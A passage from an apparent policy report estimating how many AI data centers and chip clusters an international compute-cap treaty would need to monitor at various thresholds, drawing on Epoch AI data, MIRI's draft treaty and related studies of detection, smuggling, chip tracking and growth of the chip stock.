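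A wrong guess about a site's chips can move it across a threshold. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The September copy of Epoch's data lists 32,000, with 213,211 H20s. Both figures are for the site on 3 January, so Epoch probably revised its estimate of which chips were there.

The conversion also changes over time. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the computing power per watt of leading systems had improved by a factor of 1.34 a year since 2019. At that rate, the power needed to run 10,000 H100-equivalents halves about every 2.4 years (own calculation). A list of all buildings above 10 MW would therefore miss more and more sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents.

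### Data centers of every kind

In a July 2023 survey, Pilz and Heim put the number of data centers larger than 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.1 MW, their estimate rose to between 10,000 and 30,000. They thought each range had a 70% chance of containing the true number. Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures.

The estimate for large sites combines two counts. The first is about 140 data centers above 100 MW (range 110 to 225), which comes from adding up the numbers that big technology companies report and checking the result against the industry's total power use. The second is about 400 data centers between 10 and 100 MW (range 225 to 1,100), which was estimated from the first. An industry expert said the second count was probably the right order of magnitude. The overall range of 335 to 1,325 is the sum of the two low ends and the sum of the two high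 ends.

For small sites, Pilz and Heim relied on directories. Most directories list only colocation data centers, where a company rents out space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own computers. Datacenters.com listed about 2,200 of these, while 451 Research, a market research firm, counted more than 8,500, almost four times as many, though both cover roughly the same kind of building. Pilz and Heim assumed that colocation makes up 40% of all data centers, which gives totals of 5,500 and 21,250. They chose a range reaching well above both totals because they expected the directories to miss small company-owned data centers and many in China.

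The range may still be too low. Pilz and Heim report elsewhere that colocation data centers host 30% to 50% of the world's hardware, and that most company-owned data centers are about a tenth the size of colocation ones. If company-owned sites hold at least half of the hardware and most are that small, they should outnumber colocation sites by much more than 60 to 40. The effect on the total depends on how many company-owned sites are below 0.1 MW, which nobody has measured.

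These numbers are out of date. Pilz and Heim thought data centers of 10 to 100 MW were most likely to house AI clusters, and their example was Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with about 13,000 A100s and a capacity of about 10 MW. By late November 2026, according to Epoch AI, the computing equipment at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis drew 1,246 MW. The 99 AI sites that Epoch then covered had a combined capacity of 20.4 GW including cooling. Pilz and Heim had estimated that the entire data center industry consumed about 45 GW.

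Pilz and Heim cited market forecasts of about 10% growth a year, and thought total capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year even if demand for AI exploded. If the number of sites above 10 MW had grown by 10% a year for three years, there would have been about 450 to 1,800 in mid-2026, or 900 to 3,600 at 40% a year (own rough calculation). The lower range is probably closer, because much of the new capacity has gone into very large sites.

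Pilz and Heim thought that only a small fraction of large data centers held many AI chips, but they did not estimate the fraction. So even an exact, current count of large data centers would mainly show how many buildings inspectors might have to rule out.

### The largest AI sites

Epoch AI's list of AI data centers started as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, which had 13 of the largest sites in the United States and covered about 15% of the world's AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists 86 sites, with 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026. By 3 December the share was 46%, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because the computing power at the sites and the world total are both estimates.

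Epoch's researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and then study satellite images and permits. They estimate IT power from the cooling equipment visible outside:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To convert power to chips, researchers usually assume that the owner installed whatever chips it had bought about a quarter earlier. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An early estimate for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin was much further off, at 1.5 gigawatts, because the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They recognized that this figure was unrealistic for a building of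 that size.

Epoch's list deliberately leaves out many sites. In the United States, a site must be on track for roughly 100 MW of IT power to qualify. Epoch accepts smaller sites elsewhere so that the list is less dominated by American ones. With some exceptions, it includes only sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it misses older data centers that have since received AI chips. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, and attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources, not to where companies are building.

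Epoch treats buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. A treaty might count differently. For example, Epoch's entry for xAI in Atlanta covers only xAI's chips in a building it shares with other tenants, but the "physically co-located" condition in MIRI's draft, read literally, would include the other tenants' chips too. Such cases could be common because colocation data centers host 30% to 50% of all hardware. Several small owners in one building could together exceed the threshold.

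#### Operating and planned sites

Epoch's list includes sites still under construction, so counting every entry overstates how many are operating. A table that Epoch published on 11 June 2026 gives each site's computing power at successive dates, so it can be used to identify the sites that already had working AI chips. By this report's count, the table lists 56 sites. Seventeen had no working AI chips yet, and the other 39 were all above 10,000 H100-equivalents. After correcting the Zhangbei figure, 24 of the 39 were above 100,000.

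Errors in Epoch's estimates could change the count of 24. Five of those sites were within a factor of 1.4 above 100,000, and five others were within the same factor below it. The count would be 19 if Epoch had overestimated all of the first group, and 29 if it had underestimated all of the second.

Planned sites will soon raise the count. Epoch expected nine more sites to pass 100,000 H100-equivalents between mid-June and the end of 2026, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. Existing sites are also expanding. In early November 2026, Epoch put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, with plans for 1,531 MW in 2027. By the end of the month, Epoch's figure was 1,246 MW. In Globaia's copy, the 86 sites had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents in use at the start of September and would have 64 million by 2030 if their owners completed every plan. Plans often slip, so the 2030 figure doesn't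 belong in a count of what inspectors would face today.

#### How many large sites the list could miss

Epoch's coverage figure limits how many large sites its list could be missing. If the 13.9 million H100-equivalents on the list were 44% of the world total, the total was about 31.7 million and 17.7 million were elsewhere (own calculation). If all of the missing computing power sat in sites of exactly 100,000 H100-equivalents, there would be 177 such sites, so the world could not have many more than 200 sites of that size or larger. The same calculation gives at most 1,770 missing sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

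The true numbers are probably far lower. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so the ones it has missed should be smaller on average. Some may also be far above the threshold, and each of those holds chips that could otherwise have filled several sites just above it. But if Epoch's coverage were 30%, the low end of its range in December, the limit on missing sites above 100,000 would rise to about 320.

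China could add a few facilities. Epoch reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch had put Colossus 2 at 1.1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026, so Horinger would have roughly 77,000 to 103,000 (own calculation). It may be just above the 100,000 line or well below it.

### Clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents and more

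Epoch's GPU clusters dataset includes smaller facilities. Pilz and colleagues built the first version, which covered the years up to early 2025, by searching Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and collecting systems from existing lists such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. They checked each system by hand for its chips, owner, location and opening date. This produced 501 systems from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones. They were confident that 389 of the newer systems had started operating by March 2025.

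The dataset includes a system only if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. This rule kept the work manageable, but the threshold changes over time, which makes it hard to count sites above a fixed size. The leader in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so a system equal to about 350 H100s could qualify (own calculation). According to Epoch AI, the minimum has been 1,000 H100-equivalents since the end of 2024. Some earlier entries are therefore below 1,000, and owners may have switched off the oldest machines.

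The same site can have several entries, because Epoch AI creates a new entry, linked to the old one, when an owner substantially upgrades a cluster. The dataset also includes planned systems, which are labeled separately. Epoch hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, because it fears that owners would otherwise stop publishing the data. A cluster of 1,400 H100-equivalents would appear as 1,000.

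Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power as of March 2025, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Google's TPUs are a large gap in the data, since Google uses them in its own data centers and says little about where they are. Epoch AI's page for the dataset still gives the March 2025 estimate of 10% to 20%.

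If the missing systems were about the same size as the 389 known ones, there would have been about 1,900 to 3,900 systems in total in March 2025 (own calculation, dividing 389 by 20% and by 10%). The true number could be higher, because small clusters at universities and start-ups get little press, or lower, because many of the missing chips probably belong to large technology companies with very large sites.

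### How many small sites the remaining chips could fill

There is no list of sites with a few hundred chips or fewer, but the number of chips that could be in them limits how many such sites there can be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million chips in the world, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to a named owner. Another 1.12 million had Chinese owners, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Like their world total, these figures are probably in H100-equivalents and date from the end of 2025.

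The 3.36 million H100-equivalents could fill at most (own calculation):

- about 3,400 sites of 1,000 each;
- about 34,000 sites of 100 each;
- 210,000 sites of 16 each.

The last figure is smaller than the 360,000 sets of 16 in the previous section because it leaves out China and some named owners besides the five largest. Adding the Chinese chips would raise the three ceilings to about 4,500, 45,000 and 280,000.

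MIRI's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, so an owner of eight-chip H100 servers crosses it only at the third server, and 3.36 million H100-equivalents would fill 140,000 sets of three such servers. But one server with eight B200s comes to about 20 H100-equivalents, so a single machine in a university computer room could count as a site.

These ceilings depend on the named owners keeping their chips in large sites. They mostly do, but if just 1% of their 15.7 million H100-equivalents were in sets of 16, that would add nearly 10,000 sites. The ceilings are also nearly a year old. The previous section's estimate for September 2026 is a total of 32 to 39 million H100-equivalents. If the smaller owners kept their share of that total, every ceiling would be 60% to 90% higher.

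### Why small owners dominate the count

The ceilings overstate the real numbers because they assume every site is exactly at the threshold size. A more realistic estimate needs an assumption about how computing power is distributed across site sizes. A simple one is that it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so sites of 100 to 1,000 H100-equivalents hold as much in total as sites of 1,000 to 10,000. Nobody has tested this assumption, but a calculation based on it shows why lowering the threshold adds sites so quickly.

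Suppose the 3.36 million H100-equivalents are spread in this way over sites between 16 and 100,000. The number of sites larger than a threshold T is then

N(T) = K × (1/T − 1/100,000), where K = 3.36 million ÷ ln(100,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 384,000

This gives about 35 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, 380 above 1,000, 3,800 above 100, and 24,000 above 16 (own calculation). Each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of sites by about ten, but the number of chips under monitoring grows much more slowly. In this example, sites of 1,000 or more make up under 2% of the total but hold 53% of the computing power, while those between 16 and 100 make up 84% and hold 21%.

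In Epoch's June 2026 table, computing power is concentrated in the largest sites. The 24 operating sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents had about 6.7 million between them, while the 15 sites between 10,000 and 100,000 had about 0.9 million (own calculation). The large sites mostly belong to a few companies, such as the five that Epoch AI credits with 71% of the world's AI computing power. Each additional site of that size adds hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to monitoring, but one near the bottom of the range might add 20. An inspector might still need to visit the small site, check its chips against a register and return later to check again.

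Two treaties could cover nearly the same share of the world's computing power but require tracking very different numbers of sites. Nearly all of the difference comes from owners who hold little of the total.

### The count by size

The table summarizes the estimates, leaving out planned sites and, except where noted in the last column, counting only AI sites. The ranges are this report's own calculations, and each runs from the number of sites researchers have identified to the arithmetic ceiling from this section.

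| Sites above | Identified operating AI sites | Possible range | Confidence and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 24 (June 2026) | 24 to about 200 (September 2026) | Fair. Epoch examined each identified site. The upper end assumes that all other chips sit in sites of exactly this size. |
| 10,000 | 39 (June 2026) | 39 to about 1,800 (September 2026) | Low. Pilz and Heim's 335 to 1,325 (2023) counts data centers of every kind above 10 MW. |
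| 1,000 | A few hundred (March 2025) | A few hundred to about 4,500 (end of 2025) | Low. Scaling up the GPU clusters dataset gives 1,900 to 3,900 for March 2025. |
| 100 | No list | Up to about 45,000 (end of 2025) | Very low. Pilz and Heim's 10,000 to 30,000 (2023) counts data centers of every kind above 0.1 MW. |
| 16 | No list | No estimate | None. The chips outside the traced companies could fill at most 280,000 sites of 16 (end of 2025). |

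The top two rows and the bottom three use different kinds of ceiling. At 100,000 and 10,000, the calculation spreads all the chips missing from Epoch's list over sites of the threshold size, whoever owns them. Doing the same at 1,000 would give about 18,000 sites, which would require companies like Microsoft and Google to keep millions of chips in small clusters. So for the smaller sizes, the ceiling counts only chips held by Chinese owners and by owners outside the traced companies.

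The ceiling of 45,000 sites of 100 H100-equivalents is higher than Pilz and Heim's estimate of all the data centers in the world above 0.1 MW, so it can't be close to the truth if AI chips sit only in places that a directory would list. But Pilz and Heim note that people use "data center" for anything from an office room with a dozen servers to a billion-dollar campus, and the smaller rooms seldom appear in directories. The illustration with an even spread gave 3,800 sites above 100 H100-equivalents, excluding China. A figure in the thousands or low tens of thousands seems more plausible than 45,000, but nothing published rules out either.

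The lower rows matter for planning even though the evidence for them is poor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a state trying to evade a treaty would probably spread a forbidden training run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, instead of using one large data center. It concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. A treaty that required this would fall somewhere between the second and third rows, with hundreds or thousands of sites to track.

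Inspectors would also have to check sites that turn out to be below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a treaty could exempt data centers with only a few AI chips, but the owners would have to declare their chip counts and inspectors would have to confirm them. At a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a company that declares 900 needs a visit almost as much as one that declares 1,100. If the even-spread illustration is roughly right, the smaller owners would have about 380 sites above that threshold and another 380 between 500 and 1,000 (own calculation), so checking everything down to half the threshold would double the number of visits.

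## What could be missing from the count?

A compute cap can fail if enough chips to break it are outside the facilities that inspectors monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten split the work of preventing this into three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that newly made chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to become impossible first as thresholds fall. Inspectors can watch known chips one by one at any threshold, but smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check.

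### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten take their count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset. About 4.5 million of these have no named owner. Epoch assigns 1.12 million of them to Chinese buyers and the rest to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They use that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

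The figure of one million is a judgment rather than a calculated number. The same paper puts the number of chips with no known owner at anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions.

Most of the owners in Epoch AI's "other" category have no reason to hide. Epoch AI thinks the most important of them are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. CoreWeave probably owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents. So this one well-known company probably accounts for at least a fifth of the category (own calculation). The category also includes projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that buy their own chips, and national laboratories.

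Smuggled chips are more worrying. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's figure of 1.12 million for Chinese buyers excludes them. Nvidia had already sold these chips to someone, so the world total should include them, most likely under "other" owners.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch assumes that this is between 10% and 80% of the true amount, which would put the total between about 350,000 and 2.8 million (own calculation, before Epoch's allowance for false allegations). Epoch combines this with a separate estimate from reporting on China's gray market, which has a middle value of about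 700,000. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had earlier estimated that between 20,000 and 800,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

Official trade statistics don't show exactly what the count is missing, because importing and exporting countries can report different amounts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

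If smuggling was near the top of Epoch's range, it alone would exceed Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million, so their figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as an upper limit.

Accounting errors can also be as large as the supposed gap of about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calculates the "other" group by subtracting the named owners from the total, so mistakes elsewhere end up there. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double-counting of Oracle's chips that had inflated the group by about that much. The total also omits unsold stock at Nvidia and other makers, as well as the smaller chipmakers, which could add up to about 2 million.

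An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had identified owners for 78% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but its latest list of sites covers less than half. The ownership data do not record which country the chips are in. A named company could also have undeclared sites, which the estimate of a million leaves out.

A million H100-equivalents is also too high a limit on the largest hidden cluster to be of much use. A site that size would rival Colossus 2, the largest AI data center Epoch knows of, and would draw about a gigawatt. Many small sites are more realistic. A million H100-equivalents could fill 1,000 sites of 1,000 each, or 62,500 sets of 16. The stock has also grown since. If the same 5% were missing from the 32 to 39 million estimated for September 2026, the gap would be 1.6 to 1.9 million (own calculations).

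### What a small error means for a cap

An H100 running at about 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 32 of them reach 10^24 FLOP in that time. The table compares the proposed limits with the size of the stock. We calculated all of its figures using the earlier value of 989 TFLOP/s per chip.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of 20.2 million | Time for a million H100s |
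|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 32 | 0.00016% | 17 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP (example in Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 320 | 0.0016% | 2.8 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP (bans in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre) | 32,000 | 0.16% | 12 days |

The times in the last column are minimums because they assume that a million chips work on one model without losing any speed to coordination, which no real system achieves.

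A 1% error in the world total is about 202,000 H100-equivalents. That is 6,300 times the 32 a developer needs to reach MIRI's limit in a year, and six times what it needs to reach the highest limit in the table. Epoch's ranges for most chipmakers span a factor of two. An estimate based on revenue and prices could expose a state that had left hundreds of thousands of chips out of its declaration, but it could never show that nobody was hiding 32.

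Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They don't require perfect knowledge. Whether a hundredfold delay is enough depends on the limit on training compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 0.1 days, so the delay extends the run to only 12 days, which is how long 1,000 hidden H100s would take. At 10^27 FLOP, the same delay extends the run from four months to 32 years (own calculations).

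### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the "enforcement breaking point" of each search method, meaning the size of site at which it stops working. The table compares their findings with the view of Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Satellite and aerial images | Power records | MIRI's view |
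|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | About 100 MW, enough to need large transmission lines | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable from the cooling equipment | 10 MW, which the utility can see but which resembles other heavy users | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | 1 MW, like a large hospital or cold store | Unclear |
| 100 | No distinctive sign outside | 0.1 MW, like millions of commercial customers | Quite difficult below this size |

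Cooling equipment is the main reason a site with 1,000 H100s is harder to spot than one with 10,000. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but it must remove 10 MW of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on supermarkets and mid-size offices. For about 100 H100s, ordinary packaged air conditioning is enough, and 43% of American commercial buildings have it.

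Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building. Aircraft and drones also need access to the country's airspace, which its government can refuse.

Getting power records requires the electricity company's cooperation, and a large, constant load does not prove that a site holds AI chips. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. Power records and images are independent, so together they narrow a search much more than either does alone. If each wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 100, both would wrongly flag only one in 10,000 (own calculation). Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search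 a country.

#### The test behind the 10 MW line

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on a single test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites are too few to establish where the method stops working. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16 (own calculation). The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW (roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents), so the method could stop working anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

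False alarms matter as much as misses, but Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for them. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false leads per million buildings scanned (own calculation), and someone would have to check each one.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than knowing where to look. Epoch's researchers rely on written sources for leads and expect to miss some sites because nobody has written about them. Epoch has warned, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that many data centers below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 100 MW data center has 100,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to start failing.

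#### If someone is hiding the site

Deliberate concealment makes all of these limits less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a search might find data centers with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 if it already had the chips.

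These are expert judgments, and no published test covers sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the weakest parts of their analysis. A cautious monitoring body would have to plan for undeclared facilities with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents each. By the earlier arithmetic, a facility with 32,000 could reach even the highest proposed training limit in a year.

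### MIRI's plan for finding existing chips

In an appendix to the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how governments would find chips that already exist. Each government has to find the clusters on its own territory, and other governments need good reason to believe that it has found and declared them all.

Under the plan, everyone who owns a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would first have to report it. Authorities would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, server companies and distributors, and would send inspectors to suspicious sites. Satellite images would help with large clusters, but Scher and colleagues expect them to be only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and of no use at 100. Power data would not help below 10,000.

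The plan relies mostly on people and paperwork to find small clusters. Authorities would interview technicians, encourage whistleblowers, monitor the black market and run undercover operations against illegal sellers. They could also pay owners to hand over chips or move them into monitored facilities. Firmware updates might let some chips report their location, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

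A government has fewer ways to check on a rival than to search its own territory. For checking on a rival, Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful at every size, and interviews as only somewhat useful. They trust sales records because even a secret state program probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. The smuggling estimates weaken that argument, because hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents seem to have been sold normally at first and then moved somewhere the records don't show.

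The MIRI team suggests that international inspectors could check samples of the sales data instead of reading all of it. Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If one record in 100 were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. If one in 100,000 were false, the same chance of finding one would require a sample of about 300,000 records (own calculations). With a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP, even false records that rare would matter.

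#### The schedule

The appendix gives deadlines by cluster size. The table compares those deadlines with the time a cluster would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold, using the MIRI team's figures.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the bottom of the range | Time at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 0.1 days (for 100,000) |
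| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 731 days | 117 days |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its range could finish a forbidden training run, so larger clusters in the same range could finish well before they have to register. A cluster of 900 H100s, for example, would need 13 days but would not have to be on the register until day 100 (own calculation). The schedule therefore depends on governments knowing about many of these clusters in advance. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100s before the treaty takes effect, but they don't say the same of smaller ones.

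The schedule in the appendix also conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text, because it allows up to two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The two-year limit is probably more realistic, since the team says that clusters this small will be hard to find.

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips quickly but to take much longer to register most clusters. They base this on a curve fitted to cluster data from Pilz and colleagues. Those data leave out most small clusters, so the part of the curve that matters most for the later deadlines is an extrapolation.

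### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart argue that a monitoring body should track AI chips from production onwards rather than rely on searching for data centers.

- Data centers large enough to matter may be too small to find. A site with 5,000 H100s, which could take part in a training run spread over many sites, draws only about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes.
- Most data centers are irrelevant. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of the industry's power went to work other than AI. Inspecting every medium or large data center would mean asking for access to sensitive government computers that may have nothing to do with the treaty.
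- Chips come from very few places. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip before it reaches a buyer.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the same bottleneck in more detail. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates their packaging. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and they expect this to hold for some years.

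If chips were tracked from the factory and every new one went straight into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the treaty began. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data centers, because each method can be used to catch errors in the other.

The plan's weakness is that it could miss chips sold before tracking began. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Finding those chips would depend on reports from their owners, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which they consider less reliable than monitoring factories.

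Better hardware would not solve this quickly. Scher and Thiergart discuss a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that could be added to an existing chip to report its location. They estimate it would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. But installation requires physical access to the chip, so this only helps with chips that inspectors have already found.

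Scrapped chips could also be mistaken for hidden ones. The MIRI draft would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. That rule cannot apply to chips that owners threw away before the treaty existed. Some chips sold in 2022 may already be scrap, and few owners are likely to have kept proof. An inspector comparing sales records with serial numbers would find gaps, and could not easily tell whether a missing A100 had been scrapped or hidden.

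Even a very good tracking system could miss enough chips to matter at low thresholds. If it lost track of one in every 100,000 H100s out of 20 million, 200 chips would be missing, and anyone who gathered them all could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months (own calculation). Koopmanschap and Barten accept that diverting enough chips becomes easier as the required number falls, but they see no cluster size at which tracking stops working altogether.

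The later tracking starts, the more chips inspectors would have to find by other means. Starting in September 2026 instead of at the end of 2025 would add 12 to 19 million H100-equivalents (own calculation, from the earlier estimates).

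## How fast would the stock of chips grow while a cap is in force?

Chip makers sell so much new computing power that any count taken when a treaty began would be out of date within months. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Epoch fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales, measured in H100-equivalents, and gave a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every six to eight months.

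Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a lower figure of 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Part of the difference is that the later estimate leaves out 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100 and sales grew about sixfold. Growth may also have slowed since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence for this is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

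Over one year it makes little difference which rate is right. Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year would multiply sales by about 390, and growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply them by about 98 (own calculation).

Both rates are for sales, and the stock can grow at a different rate. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025 and was expected to grow two to three times in 2026. Extending the earlier September estimate by one quarter gives 36 to 49 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which is 1.8 to 2.5 times the 20 million of a year earlier (own calculation). Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would keep rising as long as makers sold more computing power than owners scrapped.

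### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is one of the few forecasts of the world's stock of AI chips that is old enough to check. It is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

The table compares his yearly figures with Epoch's. We calculated the Epoch totals for 2024 and March 2025 by adding up Epoch's quarterly sales figures.

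| | Dean's forecast | Epoch's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| Stock, March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million |
| Produced or sold during 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 36–49 million (own projection) |
| Stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | none |

The forecast has held up well so far. Dean started from a higher total and underestimated 2025 sales, and the two errors partly cancelled out. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, the stock would have to grow two- to threefold that year, so the forecast will hold only if sales keep accelerating.

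Dean was further off on electricity. He expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, but Epoch's researchers estimate that the data centers had about 30 gigawatts of capacity by the end of that year. Some of that capacity may not have had chips installed yet. Dean also assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent, including everything else in the data center. Nvidia's recent chips need about 1,060 watts per H100-equivalent before cooling (own calculation from the figure of 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt).

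### Better chips and more chips

Dean's growth rate of 2.2 times a year combines two expected changes: chips becoming about 1.35 times more efficient and production growing about 1.65 times. The split matters to inspectors because the size of a register depends on how many chips exist, while the harm a missing chip can do depends on its speed.

His 1.65 is the growth rate of the total area of silicon, in units of one H100. The number of chips would grow more slowly, because chips are getting bigger. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be about six times as fast as an H100 and to contain about 2.4 times as much silicon. If all chips followed that pattern over three years, each year's new chips would be about 1.8 times as fast as the previous year's, and the number of chips would grow by a factor of only about 1.2 a year (own calculation).

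Epoch's sales table supports the lower number. Makers sold about 7.7 million chips in the first nine months of 2025, up from 6.0 million in the same months of 2024. The number of chips sold grew 1.3 times, while the computing power sold grew 2.8 times (own calculation). The average chip sold went from 0.57 to 1.26 H100-equivalents. Growth in the number of chips could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.5 times, because Epoch later cut its Trainium2 estimates and the table has no rows for Amazon's older chips after 2024.

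Google's orders followed the same pattern over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 and that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 a year later. The number of chips barely changed, but their total computing power rose from 0.8 million to 2 million H100-equivalents. Chip numbers can also grow in bursts. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

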